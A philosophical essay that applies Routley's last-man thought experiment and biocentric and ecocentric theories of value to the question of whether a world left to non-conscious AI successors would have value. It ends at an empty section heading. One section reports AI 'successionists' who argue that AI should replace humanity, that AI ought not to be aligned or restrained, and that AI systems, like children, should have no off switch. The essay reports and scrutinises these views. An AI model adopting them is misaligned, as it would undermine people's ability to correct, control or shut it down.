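# The last-man thought experiment and the value of a world left to non-conscious AI

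## Routley's last man and the question about AI successors

The last-man case is a thought experiment in environmental ethics, the study of what people owe to the natural world. The philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Richard Sylvan, presented it in 1973. He imagined the last human killing every other living thing within reach, and held that this would be wrong even though no human suffers. Many philosophers have concluded that nature has value even with nobody left to use it or look at it.

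The case now bears on whether a world left to non-conscious AI would have value, a question Routley did not raise. Some people who work on AI would be content for AI systems to take over from humanity, and those systems might feel nothing. Someone who thinks a forest has value with nobody there to see it might have to say the same about a world of unfeeling machines. But the judgement about the forest may depend on something living nature has and machines lack.

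### The last man

Routley (1973) described the last man in one sentence of *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?*, a six-page paper for the World Congress of Philosophy in Bulgaria. The man has survived "the collapse of the world system" and goes about "eliminating, as far as he can, every living thing", plants as well as animals. Routley added in parentheses that the killing may be painless, as in a well-run abattoir. Environmental ethics was just forming as a subject at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, its founders questioned the assumed moral superiority of humans over other species and looked for rational arguments that nature has value of its own.

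Routley's target was a principle that Barkley and Seckler, in a 1972 book on economic growth, offered as a summary of the liberal philosophy of the Western world: people should be able to do what they wish, provided that they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably. Routley called this the freedom principle, and also "basic (human) chauvinism". He thought it lay at the core of a family of Western ethical systems, so refuting it would refute them too. *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, a 1979 paper he wrote with the philosopher Val Routley, explains the word "chauvinism": chauvinists treat whatever lies outside their own class as substantially inferior, without sufficient justification. As the Routleys later noted, John Stuart Mill would have rejected the clause about self-harm, and the argument is unchanged without it.

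The details of the story rule out the usual objections to what the man does. He harms no other people, because nobody else is alive and nobody will be born, and no animal suffers, because he kills painlessly. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, adds that the destruction could begin after the man's death, so that nothing he destroys could have been of further use to him. A thing has instrumental value as a means to something else, and intrinsic value for its own sake. With no humans left, the forests and the fish have no instrumental value for any human. Routley still thought that the man acts impermissibly.

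Lamb sets the argument out as a modus tollens, the pattern in which one rejects a claim because something false follows from it:

1. If the freedom principle is true, what the last man does is permissible.
2. What the last man does is not permissible.
3. Therefore the freedom principle is not true.

The reasoning is valid, so a defender of the principle has to give up one of the premises.

Whether the freedom principle permits the killing depends on what counts as harming others. If "others" means other humans, the principle plainly permits it. If "others" includes animals, the principle permits it only if harm requires suffering. Someone who thinks a painless death harms a deer by taking away the rest of its life will say that the principle already forbids most of what the last man does, and will see much less need for a new ethic. The Routleys were aware of this objection. Discussing a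 companion example about wilderness, they wrote that it needs a version without sentient individuals if it is to count clearly against the defenders of animals. Such a version contains no beings capable of pleasant or unpleasant experience, so the argument depends entirely on the plants.

Don Mannison, a philosopher at the University of Queensland, attacked the verdict itself in a 1975 talk. He accepted that the principle permits the act but was not convinced that the act is wrong. He thought the case appeals to how a situation feels, and he asked what anyone could say to a large group of people who did not share the feeling. Mannison wanted to know which answer is right, and a survey would only show which is common. His objection has no quick answer, because the argument relies entirely on a judgement about one very odd situation. Lamb's minimal claim is that the example works as an "intuition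 pump", a story that shows many people that they already value parts of nature for their own sake. That is worth knowing, but it does not establish how people ought to act, which is what Routley wanted to show.

Robert Elliot raised a different doubt at a conference in 1978, suggesting that traditional ethics might survive even if the freedom principle fails. On preference utilitarianism, a state of affairs has value if it satisfies somebody's desires, whether or not that person ever feels satisfied. So if Routley, in 1978, wants stands of mountain ash to be growing in 2078, that is a reason to count their growing then as good, and enough desires of this kind would make the last man's destruction wrong. Routley had in effect answered this in 1973 with the example of blue whales. If human preferences settle the matter, the whales' survival depends on whether enough people happen to have heard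 of them, or seen them on television, and care. Lamb adds that the last man has preferences too, and that the destruction satisfies them. Elliot seems right that a traditional theory can imply that the last man acts wrongly, but it does so only when people happen to want the right things.

### The last people

One might try to repair the freedom principle by adding a third condition, that nobody may wilfully destroy natural resources. As Routley describes him, the last man could be killing for no particular reason, which the new condition would forbid. It would also make the principle consistent with two gentler Western traditions that Routley discussed, one in which humans are stewards who manage the Earth without depleting it, and another in which their role is to cooperate with nature and perfect it.

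Routley wrote the last-people case to defeat this repair. Radiation has made reproduction impossible, and the many people still alive know they are the last. They humanely exterminate the wild animals, eliminate the fish of the seas, put all arable land under intensive cultivation, and turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations. Their reasons are familiar: they believe it is the way to salvation, or they are meeting reasonable needs, or the work keeps people from brooding on their extinction. None of this is wilful destruction, yet on Routley's view they too have behaved badly, because they have largely destroyed the natural ecosystems and will leave behind "an ugly and largely wrecked place". Since no one will come after them, they also cannot be harming later generations, which is the objection most people would otherwise raise.

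The last people's motive is essential to the case. Lamb points out that Routley deliberately gave them decent reasons, since bitter people would be vandals, whom the repaired principle could condemn. J. Baird Callicott, a prominent early reader, got this wrong in the first issue of the journal *Environmental Ethics* in 1979, where he described the last people as acting out of bitterness.

Lamb also uses the last-people case in a way that Routley did not mention. The last man gains little or nothing by his killing, so there is little to weigh against the loss. The last people gain food, employment and peace of mind, so anyone who condemns them must hold that what they destroy outweighs those benefits. This judgement is stronger than the one about the last man, and so easier to reject. A reader who is sure that the last man does wrong might reasonably be unsure whether a doomed population should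 give up these benefits to save a forest. The last-people case is also closer to AI, since machines that covered the Earth with power stations would presumably have a purpose in doing so.

Routley tried one more repair to the principle, which was to count as harm whatever would harm people if they were present. He called this "none too adequate" and suspected that it would be better to scrap the principle. Lamb objects that the repair keeps human benefit as the measure and extends it to imaginary humans. A last man who followed the repaired principle might have to spare little besides the scenic valleys.

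### From a wrong act to a valuable world

The 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic value, as Lamb's reading of the text shows, although people often summarise it as an argument that nature has intrinsic value, as does an abstract in one online bibliography. If the last-man case succeeds, it shows that the freedom principle is false and that any replacement must be able to condemn acts on "environmental grounds". Routley left the nature of those grounds open, but said that they need not be rights. It can be wrong to mutilate a tree, he wrote, without the tree having a right not to be mutilated.

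Seven years later, Richard and Val Routley extended the argument to value in "Human Chauvinism and Environmental Ethics" (1980), which they had been presenting in draft since 1974. They paired the freedom principle, which concerns what people may do, with a principle about what is good. It holds that a thing has value only if it is of use or concern to humans (or persons), or is a product of their labour or ingenuity, and that nothing else needs to be considered in deciding what is best. The Routleys used the last man and the last people as counterexamples to both principles. They now said that the last man does wrong because he destroys things of value. They argued that an adequate ethic would permit less than the Western one and would recognise non-instrumental value in more things.

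Someone can agree that the last man acts wrongly without accepting the further claim that his act is wrong because of what the world loses. They may instead put it down to something ugly in him. Reaching a conclusion about the world requires comparing worlds directly, as G. E. Moore did in 1903 with a beautiful world and an ugly one that nobody will ever see. The further claim is the one that matters for the question about AI, because after humanity there is no human conduct left to judge, only the value of the world.

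Philosophers who accept that the last man destroys something of intrinsic value disagree about what it is. He destroys organisms, species and ecosystems all at once, so his case is compatible with each of their views. Biocentrists hold that every individual living thing has moral status (environmental ethicists often say "moral considerability"), meaning that it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. They usually argue that an organism has a good of its own. For example, drought is bad for an oak and rain is good for it, whatever anyone else wants. Ecocentrists find intrinsic value in ecological wholes, such as species and ecosystems. Philosophers also disagree about whether anything can have value without a valuer, a being able to value things.

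Sentientists reject both the biocentric and ecocentric views. They hold that only beings capable of experience have moral status. The wider form of sentientism relevant here also holds that nothing has value in a world without experience. Experience here means consciousness. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is for a bat or a human but presumably not for a stone. Sentience is narrower, since it requires pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

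In attacking human chauvinism, the Routleys rejected consciousness as a reason to treat everything non-human as a mere instrument. Their 1979 paper listed about thirty features that might justify such treatment, from using tools to making jokes. The right feature would have to belong to all properly functioning humans and to nothing else, and explain why things without it may serve as mere instruments. The Routleys judged that consciousness meets neither requirement, because some non-humans have it and it does not explain why whatever lacks it should count only as a tool.

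The charge that consciousness does not explain the cut-off is much more contentious, and the Routleys referred to it only by a number in brackets, without arguing for it separately. A sentientist will answer that consciousness does explain the cut-off, because nothing can matter to a thing that has no experiences. The Routleys allowed that a class of all sentient creatures would be less arbitrary than a class of all humans, though they thought that problems of coherence would remain. If they were right that consciousness does not explain the cut-off, the most obvious reason for calling a world of unfeeling machines worthless is gone, but that does not show that such a world has value, any more than it shows that gravel does.

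### The forest world and the machine world

Two imaginary worlds are useful for comparison. The forest world contains only living things that feel nothing, such as plants, fungi and microbes, and roughly matches the wilderness without sentient individuals that the Routleys asked for. It excludes sentient animals because a reader who condemns the last man may be thinking of the whales and the deer. The Ethics Centre's *Thought Experiment* (2021), a popular account of Routley's case, describes a garden on a planet with no sentient life and asks whether it is better for the garden to exist than not, and whether it matters if it withers.

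The same account describes a case from the American philosopher Mary Anne Warren, in which an escaped laboratory virus kills all humans and animals. Warren thinks it would be worse if the virus killed all the plants too. Those who agree with her seem to think the plants have value that does not depend on anyone's experience, unless they are influenced by the thought that a planet with plants might one day have animals again. The forest world must also rule out the return of animals, or its plants keep some instrumental value.

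AI successors are AI systems that keep operating after humans are gone or have lost control of the future. The machine world is a world run by AI successors in which nothing has conscious experience. Its AI systems might build and repair things, trade, prove theorems and send probes to other stars, but none of this would feel like anything to them.

In the thought experiment, the machine world is stipulated to contain no experience. Whether future AI would be conscious is disputed, but the thought experiment doesn't depend on settling that. If the successors had rich and happy lives, a sentientist could value their world for the same reason as a world of happy humans, and nobody would need Routley's last man to make the case. Even a few contented minds in the machine world would change the question, but they are hard to keep out, because most people who picture a system that talks, plans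 and explores will also imagine that it is conscious.

In the AI version of the last-man case, the last human knows that AI systems will keep running after she dies and that they feel nothing. She can leave them running or shut them all down. Nobody will ever benefit or suffer from her choice. Does she do wrong if she shuts them down, and is anything lost?

Many people who condemn Routley's last man will not be inclined to condemn her, and they need to explain the difference. It may be that nobody designed the forest, or that an oak, unlike a server, has a good of its own. If no such difference holds up, they have to think better of the machine world or trust their judgement about the forest less. Even someone who would leave the machines running might refuse to create such a world if it meant losing a living one.

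### Who wants AI successors

Some people argue that AI should succeed humanity. Sigal Samuel calls them AI successionists in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). They think AI is humanity's rightful heir and could become its moral superior. They believe it is wrong to restrain such systems, or even to align them with human values as most AI companies try to do, and that humans should hand over the world even if this leads to human extinction.

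Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised two symposia on the idea in 2025 under the name "Worthy Successor". About a hundred guests attended the one in San Francisco, according to a WIRED report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in part. Faggella told the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition" and not about AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity". At the other, held in September at the New York Academy of Sciences, Samuel found people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks involved in US government AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called him brave and said that most people in the room disagreed. The attendance is evidence that some people who build AI are willing to hear the view, but not of how many hold it.

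Elon Musk has moved at least some way towards it. In an August 2014 tweet, quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for what came next. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing more to do. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collected the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines. The remark fits that reading but doesn't require it, since one can hope both that superintelligence spreads through space and that people are still around. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean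 Success* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that he was still drawing attention to the risks of AI.

Successionists disagree about whether a successor has to be conscious. Faggella's argument in New York clearly requires it. He described a "flame of consciousness", the capacity for experience and moral value, which may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He said humanity carries it for now, but AI might carry it much further and experience bliss that humans cannot imagine. By that standard the machine world would be a disaster, because nothing in it would be conscious. Shapiro (2026), in *AI Is Not Your Tool or Slave. It Is Your Successor*, a commentary by a writer who once held the view himself, presents Faggella's case in terms of "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. That standard is vaguer, and it is less clear that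 an unfeeling machine would fail it.

Others set no such condition, at least in what they have said publicly. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the movement called effective accelerationism, has faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems, and has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Intelligence is his measure, and it seems to be the measure of Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, who asked why AI should not become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter. Sutton compared AI systems to children, whom no parent would want to fit with an off switch, and said that there is nothing sacred about human DNA. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts the interview in which he made these remarks. A researcher from a major AI company gave Samuel another reason for being content if humans do not survive,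 saying that the human spirit will in some sense live on because the AIs were trained on human text.

These people would not necessarily welcome the machine world. Someone who compares AIs to children may well be assuming that AIs have inner lives. Musk may be assuming this too, since Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote, in a post that Torres reproduces, that Musk had recently suggested that AI models have "moral patienthood" (moral status). Still, if a civilisation is judged by intelligence alone, a brilliant one that feels nothing meets the standard, and anyone who wants to reject it needs a further criterion.

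Many people who expect humanity to give way are not successionists. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes people who would let newly built AIs displace humans from those who want humans to become something else, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres, a fierce critic of both camps, thinks biological humanity would die out either way. But people who want to upload their minds hope to go on having experiences, and they are not planning for the machine world.

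Some people expect humans to survive under the rule of AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing Over Humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI lab who saw permanent human disempowerment as all but settled, and as much better than everybody dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei Disavowed AI Handoverism. I Don't Believe Him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handing over control. In one sense, the surviving humans would have lost the future, and the AI systems would count as successors. But the world would still contain people who enjoy their lives, so it would not be a machine world, and a sentientist could easily find value in it.

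Samuel replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a natural reply to someone who is cheerful about extinction, but it is close to the view the Routleys set out to refute. Anyone who gives it has to either explain why burning down the forest world would be wrong or accept that it wouldn't be.

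## The case that living nature has value with no one to observe it

### The charge of chauvinism

The reply that value is always value to someone has an older relative, which the Routleys tried to refute in 1979. Routley and Routley thought that many philosophers relied on it without stating its premises, so they stated them:

1. Values depend on what valuers prefer.
2. What valuers prefer depends on their own interests.
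3. Valuers are humans.
4. Therefore values depend on human interests.

If this is sound, the only reason to spare the forest world is to serve some human interest, and with no humans left there is no reason to spare it.

The Routleys called this the Group Selfishness argument and thought that premise 2 was the mistake. They compared the premise to the claim that everyone is always selfish because everyone acts on their own preferences. A person's own preferences need not be about that person. Someone may campaign for years, and make sacrifices, to save a wilderness she never expects to visit. One can insist that she must have an "interest" in knowing that the place exists, but if everything she values counts as one of her interests, the conclusion is only the platitude that values depend on what valuers value. The Routleys found it curious that philosophers who were sure they could refute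 the individual version still accepted the group one.

They also argued that nobody can treat everything as a means. If a forest is good because it supplies timber, and timber is good because it makes people better off, then making people better off is either good for its own sake or good for something further. The regress stops only if we accept that something has intrinsic value. Once we accept that, we can no longer reject the intrinsic value of forests on the ground that intrinsic value is too mysterious to believe in.

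Replacing "humans" with "animals" in premise 3 leads to what the Routleys called animal chauvinism, and premise 2 is no more plausible in that version. The Routleys still thought that different kinds of obligation apply to different things, which they pictured as a nest of rings. Every kind applies to the intelligent, social creatures in the middle. The duty not to cause suffering applies to all sentient creatures but makes no sense for a tree. Fewer kinds of obligation apply to trees and rocks, which are in the outer rings, but people can still have duties concerning them.

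The picture does not explain why a tree belongs in the outer rings, let alone a rock. In *Environmental Philosophy*, a survey of Australian work in the field, Mathews (2010) judged the Routleys' own arguments for intrinsic value in nature far from adequate. Biocentrists and ecocentrists have tried to offer better arguments.

### Goodpaster's doubt about sentience

Kenneth Goodpaster did much to shape early biocentrism in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), which Attfield (2008) reprinted in *The Ethics of the Environment*. Goodpaster agreed that any being able to suffer has moral status, but found no good reason to deny it to everything else. Peter Singer had written that where there is no capacity for suffering or happiness, there is nothing to take into account. William Frankena had asked why he should respect a tree's location any more than that of a stone in his driveway. Goodpaster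 answered that life is clearly something to take into account, because living things, unlike stones, can benefit and be harmed.

Goodpaster's best-known argument is biological. Animals that feel pain and pleasure are better at anticipating and avoiding threats to their lives, which is presumably why the capacity evolved. Pain and pleasure are therefore signals of how well an organism is doing. Goodpaster quoted Mark Lipsey, who had compared pleasure to applause, which is a sign that a job was done well but is not the job itself. If feelings exist to serve life, it seems odd to give moral status only to beings that have them, and not to living things that can do well or badly without them. Goodpaster added that evolution might have produced, or might still produce, beings that maintain and advance their lives without any pain or pleasure.

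Goodpaster said that the biology suggests his conclusion without proving it, but it may not even suggest it. The reason a capacity evolved does not settle its value. Parental love presumably evolved because loved children survived more often, yet few parents think love matters only as a means to the survival of their genes. A sentientist can similarly say that pleasure may have evolved as a signal but is now valuable in itself. Goodpaster's argument does make it harder to treat sentience as the obvious limit of moral concern.

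Goodpaster's reply to Joel Feinberg seems stronger. Feinberg had argued for drawing the line at minds because only a being with interests can benefit from what others do, or have someone speak on its behalf, and interests require desires or aims. Goodpaster agreed that a being with moral status must be able to benefit, but he denied that benefiting requires a mind. Feinberg himself had distinguished plants from "mere things", because conditions can be good or bad for a plant. If someone proposes paving the ground around a tree for a car park, another person can speak up for the tree's need for sun and water, and everyone will understand what she means.

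Feinberg explained plants' apparent needs by saying that humans assign plants their functions, so the needs are really ours. Goodpaster found this absurd because it implies that people gave trees the task of growing. He is surely right about a wild oak. But humans do assign machines their tasks, and whether a machine can have needs of its own depends on which theory of function one accepts.

He also suspected that the attachment to sentience came from the theory that pleasure is the only good thing anyone can receive. On that theory, only beings that feel pleasure can receive anything good. He said that neither view entails the other, but someone who thinks that health or knowledge is good apart from how it feels has less reason to limit moral concern to sentient beings.

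Goodpaster's conclusion is more modest than it may sound, because having moral status means only counting for something, and he left open how much. A person may count for far more than a cabbage. He borrowed his definition of life from Kenneth Sayre's book on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. A living system maintains low entropy, which roughly means that it stays highly ordered. It gathers energy through metabolism and uses feedback to keep in balance with its surroundings. Goodpaster thought this showed that moral concern belongs with "self-sustaining organization" that holds out against disorder. When critics objected that the whole biosphere might then qualify, he saw no reason to deny it moral status. The definition requires metabolism but does not mention cells or carbon, which leaves open what else might meet it.

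### Taylor's teleological centres of life

Paul Taylor built a full theory on similar foundations in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981). The theory combines a set of beliefs about the living world, an attitude of respect that those beliefs support, and rules of conduct for people who have that attitude. Taylor expanded the article into a book, *Respect for Nature*, in 1986.

Taylor's central idea is that each organism is a teleological (goal-directed) centre of life. Its internal processes and outward behaviour tend to keep it alive and to let it reproduce and adapt as its surroundings change. Taylor thought that we can take up an oak's standpoint by asking what helps or hinders it, and that this question has a true answer even though the oak has no goal in mind. For example, heavy machinery that compacts the soil over an oak's roots harms the tree, though the tree feels no pain.

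That an oak has a good of its own is, on this view, a biological fact. Inherent worth is a moral matter: a being has it if people ought to protect or promote its good for that being's own sake. To get from the fact to the worth, Taylor asked his readers to accept four beliefs, which he called the biocentric outlook:

- Humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other living things.
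- All living things depend on one another in a single web.
- Each organism is a teleological centre of life, pursuing its own good in its own way.
- Humans are not inherently superior to other living things.

Taylor thought that someone who sees the world this way will find it fitting to respect every organism, which means regarding it as having inherent worth. Abplanalp, in *Respect for Nature*, a review of the book, sees a resemblance to Kant. Kant held that all persons are ends in themselves simply because they are persons, whatever their talents, and Taylor made the same kind of claim about organisms.

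The belief most readers resist is that humans are not superior to other species. Taylor argued that people think humans superior because they judge other species by human standards. Humans are better than monkeys at mathematics, but monkeys are better climbers and would gain nothing from mathematics. According to *Species Equality and Moral Theory*, Taylor did not claim to deduce the denial of human superiority from the other three beliefs, only that anyone who holds them will find it unreasonable to think humans superior. He concluded that every species deserves equal concern from moral agents.

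Gene Spitler objected that if all living things had equal worth, killing wildflowers would be as reprehensible as killing humans. In *In Defense of Biocentrism*, Taylor (1983) argued that the outlook was reasonable despite this and other objections. His book later added rules for conflicts between humans and other organisms. These rules allow people to kill in self-defence, for example, and sometimes to destroy plants and animals to build a library or a museum, provided that they do as little harm as they can and make amends. It is hard to reconcile equal worth with letting people clear a meadow for a library, since no one would let them clear a village for the same purpose.

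Biocentrists can hold that the last man acts wrongly without claiming that all living things count equally. He gains almost nothing from destroying plants, so his act is wrong if each plant counts for even a little. How much each plant counts matters only when there are benefits to weigh against the loss, as in the last-people case.

### Whether a good of its own is enough

The malaria parasite is a teleological centre of life. It feeds and reproduces, and things can go well or badly for it. Yet Mathews recounts that the philosopher McCloskey thought it self-evident that neither the malaria parasite nor the tapeworm has any intrinsic or instrumental value. If he was right about either organism, having a good of its own is not enough to make a thing matter morally.

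Robin Attfield, who defends a form of biocentrism, remarked in 1981 that trees might have a good of their own and still have no value of their own. The American philosopher Holmes Rolston tried to close this gap in *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value* (1994). He pointed out that "benefit" is a value word everywhere else, and argued that if we grant that a tree benefits from sunlight, it makes no sense to ask whether sunlight is valuable to the tree. He conceded that nothing matters *to* a plant, because it feels nothing, but held that things do matter *for* it.

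This answers a slightly different question from Attfield's. Sunlight may well be valuable to the tree, but it does not follow that the tree is valuable or that anyone has a reason to give it light. Mosquitoes are valuable to the malaria parasite in the same sense. Sentientists think the missing element is sentience, and Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings* holds that being sentient is what is valuable, not merely being alive.

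In the 1986 book, Taylor accepted that someone could consistently admit that a plant has a good of its own and deny any duty to protect it. The biocentric outlook was supposed to close this gap, but it can do so only for people who find the outlook convincing. A similar gap exists for everyone. The fact that an injury is bad for a dog does not by itself show that anybody else has a reason to prevent it, though most people draw that conclusion so easily that they don't notice the step.

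Direct judgements about cases may support the claim that unobserved living nature has value, even though the theory cannot. Attfield describes three planets that Donald Scherer imagined in 1982. Lifeless has no organisms. Flora, which is close to the forest world, has organisms that photosynthesise, repair themselves and reproduce. Those on Fauna can also move and perceive. Scherer saw nothing intrinsically wrong with destroying Lifeless, but he expected most people to think that destroying Flora would be intrinsically wrong, and so to recognise intrinsic value on a planet without sentience. Attfield thinks this supports a broad view of intrinsic value but adds that not everyone shares the judgement.

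Relying on Flora, or on the last man, limits the case for biocentrism. If people believe that plants have worth because they judge that destroying Flora would be wrong, then biocentrism organises and explains that judgement but gives it little independent support. The judgement also does not automatically extend to other things that have a good of their own. A planet of self-repairing machines is not Lifeless, Flora or Fauna, so it would need a separate judgement.

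### Leopold's land ethic

Ecocentrists base their case on communities. Aldo Leopold, an American forester and wildlife manager, opened *The Land Ethic* (1949) with Odysseus, who came home from Troy and hanged a dozen slave-girls on one rope. The hanging raised no question of right and wrong because the girls were property. Leopold thought people still treated land as mere property. He proposed enlarging the moral community to include soils, waters, plants and animals, with humans as ordinary members rather than conquerors. By his well-known standard, an act is right if it helps to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of this community and wrong if it tends the other way.

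Leopold did not define these words, but his account of how land works gives some idea of what he meant. Energy from the sun enters through plants and passes up through insects, birds and rodents to the large carnivores, and death and decay return it to the soil. He pictured this as a pyramid, which evolution has made taller and more intricate by adding species. The flow of energy depends on the pyramid's structure, which is the characteristic kinds and numbers of species, and "integrity" seems to mean that this structure is intact. He described the land's health as its capacity to renew itself.

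Leopold doubted that people could sell, eat or otherwise profit from more than five per cent of Wisconsin's 22,000 native species of higher plants and animals. He thought the rest were entitled to continue anyway, because they are members of the biotic community and, he believed, its stability depends on its integrity.

Some of Leopold's own examples count against that belief. Western Europe has lost some of its large animals since Caesar's time, farmers have turned its swampy forests into meadows, and many of its plants were introduced. Yet Leopold judged that its soil was still fertile, with the help of imported nutrients, and that the new structure seemed to function and persist. So land can be fairly stable without being intact. In discussing Rolston's early work, Attfield raises the more basic problem that it is unclear what makes something the same ecosystem over time, and so even less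 clear what its integrity would be. Leopold might not have been troubled by this, because he was writing for farmers and foresters, who can often tell an eroding hillside from a healthy one without a definition.

Leopold gave no theory of why a community should have moral standing. J. Baird Callicott built one from the ideas of David Hume and Charles Darwin. Hume held that morality rests on feelings such as sympathy, and Darwin explained how such feelings could have evolved among animals that survived by living in groups. Callicott argued that people have these feelings towards whoever they recognise as fellow members of their community, and that ecology shows this community includes the plants, animals and soil around them. He concluded that people who understand ecology will come to feel obligations to it. This was also his answer to Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is".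 In Attfield's account, Callicott derived the "ought" from facts about how to reach ends that people already share.

In 1980 Callicott concluded that the good of the biotic community is the measure of right and wrong, and that individuals' moral worth depends on what they contribute to it. Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, called this kind of view "environmental fascism" because it seems to permit culling people as readily as deer. Callicott later said that the land ethic adds to people's older duties to family and fellow humans rather than replacing them. That makes the theory much easier to accept, but it also means that people can no longer decide what to do from the land ethic alone.

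What the last man and the last people do is wrong by Leopold's standard. But Callicott's view is hard to use in support of the claim that the forest would have value with nobody there, because he holds that value comes from conscious valuers, even when they value something for its own sake.

### Rolston on value before observers

Rolston thought that nature had value before humans existed. His first example was a free-tailed bat that leaves Bracken Cave in Texas in total darkness, catches 500 to 1,000 insects an hour, and returns to find and nurse her own pup. He found it absurd to say that nothing valued anything until humans arrived. Most sentientists would agree with him about the bat but disagree when he extends the claim to plants.

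A plant repairs its injuries, regulates the toxins it makes against grazing animals, and can reject a genetically incompatible graft. The information in its DNA guides all this. Rolston called that information a "normative set" because it distinguishes the state the plant is in from the state it ought to be in. He argued that the plant defends the second state, so that state is valued, and organisms without feelings therefore have value even though they cannot be aware of it.

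Rolston's argument depends heavily on words like "defends" and "ought". A sceptic can accept every fact in his botany and say only that plants that made toxins left more descendants, so many plants now make toxins. Rolston replied that his critics assume that only conscious valuing is real valuing, which is the point in dispute. That is true, but he needs more than a vocabulary that assumes his own view. Rolston (2001), in *Naturalizing values*, emphasised that biologists regularly discover "survival value", but in biology the phrase means only that a trait helps its bearers survive and reproduce, as many of the malaria parasite's traits do.

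Rolston's claims about evolution as a whole are more original. By his figures, the number of species on Earth has risen from zero to five million or more over geological time. Single-celled organisms gave rise to multicellular ones, and photosynthesis came to support animals that swim, walk and fly. Sensation and finally persons appeared later. Organisms defend themselves and their kinds, while ecosystems produce new kinds. Rolston called this productivity "systemic value" and thought it more fundamental than the value of anything it produces. It would be foolish, he wrote, to value the golden eggs and disvalue the goose that lays them. He found it incredible that humans, who arrived so late, should have brought all the value with them.

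The goose is a good but ambiguous image, because most people would value a goose that lays golden eggs for its eggs. Rolston said this would be a mistake but did not quite show why. His history is also most impressive when it reaches eyes, brains and minds, and a sentientist can admire all of that while holding that nothing had value until some creature felt something. The forest world is a fairer test, because evolution there would keep producing mosses, ferns and trees for as long as the planet lasted, but never an animal. Rolston would find value in this, since he found it "wherever there is positive creativity". Taken literally, that phrase does not restrict value to living things.

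### An invasive vine

Biocentrists and ecocentrists agree about the last man but give different advice in many real cases. Suppose people once brought a climbing vine to an island, and it is now smothering a forest of forty native tree species. Ten thousand vines will eventually kill two thousand trees. Only one human is left, who could pull up the vines.

On Taylor's theory each vine has the same inherent worth as each tree, and there are more vines. The forest itself has no further claim, because Taylor thought that only individuals are alive and therefore that only individuals have moral standing, as the teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* explain. A companion set, *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, lists a duty not to harm organisms and another not to interfere with wild nature, in which, in a sense,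 nothing goes wrong. All this suggests leaving the vines alone. A follower of Taylor could reply that humans caused the trouble and owe the trees some restitution, but this would mean killing vines that are not to blame.

An ecocentrist will probably pull up the vines. Leopold would not have objected to the vine merely because it was foreign. He observed that bluegrass took over the cane-lands of Kentucky and withstood hard use by settlers, and that nobody knew whether it was native or had arrived accidentally from Europe. He cared whether a species kept energy moving through the land, and a vine that kills forty kinds of tree is unlikely to do that. Rolston accepted killing individuals for the sake of a larger whole. He wrote that when a wolf tears up an elk, the elk is in distress but the species is not, and that where predators have gone, wildlife managers may have to cull a species for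 its own benefit.

Biocentrists and ecocentrists judge variations of the last-man case differently. If the last man destroys nine in ten plants of every species but leaves enough for the forest to recover within a few centuries, a biocentrist of Taylor's kind will count billions of wrongs, whereas an ecocentrist may think it not much worse than a great fire. If he instead digs up the last twelve orchids of a rare species, the biocentrist will count twelve deaths, while the ecocentrist will mourn the loss of a lineage that may be millions of years old. Many people will think both acts are bad, which suggests that ordinary judgements about nature draw on more than one source of value.

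These theories rely mainly on five features, which do not always occur together. Here is how they apply to a single oak, the island's forest, and the island after the vine has killed everything else.

| Feature | A single oak | The island's forest | Only vines left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Yes, in its members | Yes, in each vine |
| Self-maintenance | Yes | Yes, if it renews its soil and replaces its dead | Yes for each vine, doubtful for the island |
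| Diversity | No | Yes | No |
| Integrity, in Leopold's sense | No | Yes | No |
| Evolutionary history | Yes, as one member of a lineage | Yes, of many lineages living together | Only the vine's own |

Goodpaster and Taylor rely on life and self-maintenance, so the last column is less of a problem for them than for Leopold and Callicott, who care about integrity. Rolston draws on all five properties, especially diversity and evolutionary history.

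Bruckner, a philosopher at Penn State, argues that an entity has a good of its own if it is "autopoietic", meaning that it continually produces and renews itself in a way that suits its environment. He offers this as a middle position between requiring sentience and attributing a good to anything organised around a goal. If he is right, being alive matters because living things renew themselves. Every familiar thing that does this is alive, but whether something must be alive to do it is a further question.

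Unlike the other properties, evolutionary history can't be established by inspecting the forest as it is today. A perfect copy, planted last year from manufactured seeds, would have the same species in the same numbers and would renew itself just as well. Robert Elliot thought the copy would still be worth less than the original forest, just as a forged painting is worth less than the original painting.

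## The sentientist case that a world without experience has no value

Life, diversity and a long evolutionary history can all exist on a planet where nothing feels anything, but sentientists think that none of them gives a world value by itself. Their case usually starts from interests, meaning a being's stakes in how things turn out, such as a dog's stake in being fed. Joel Feinberg, whose view Goodpaster attacked, and Peter Singer both argued that plants have no interests.

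### Why trees have no interests

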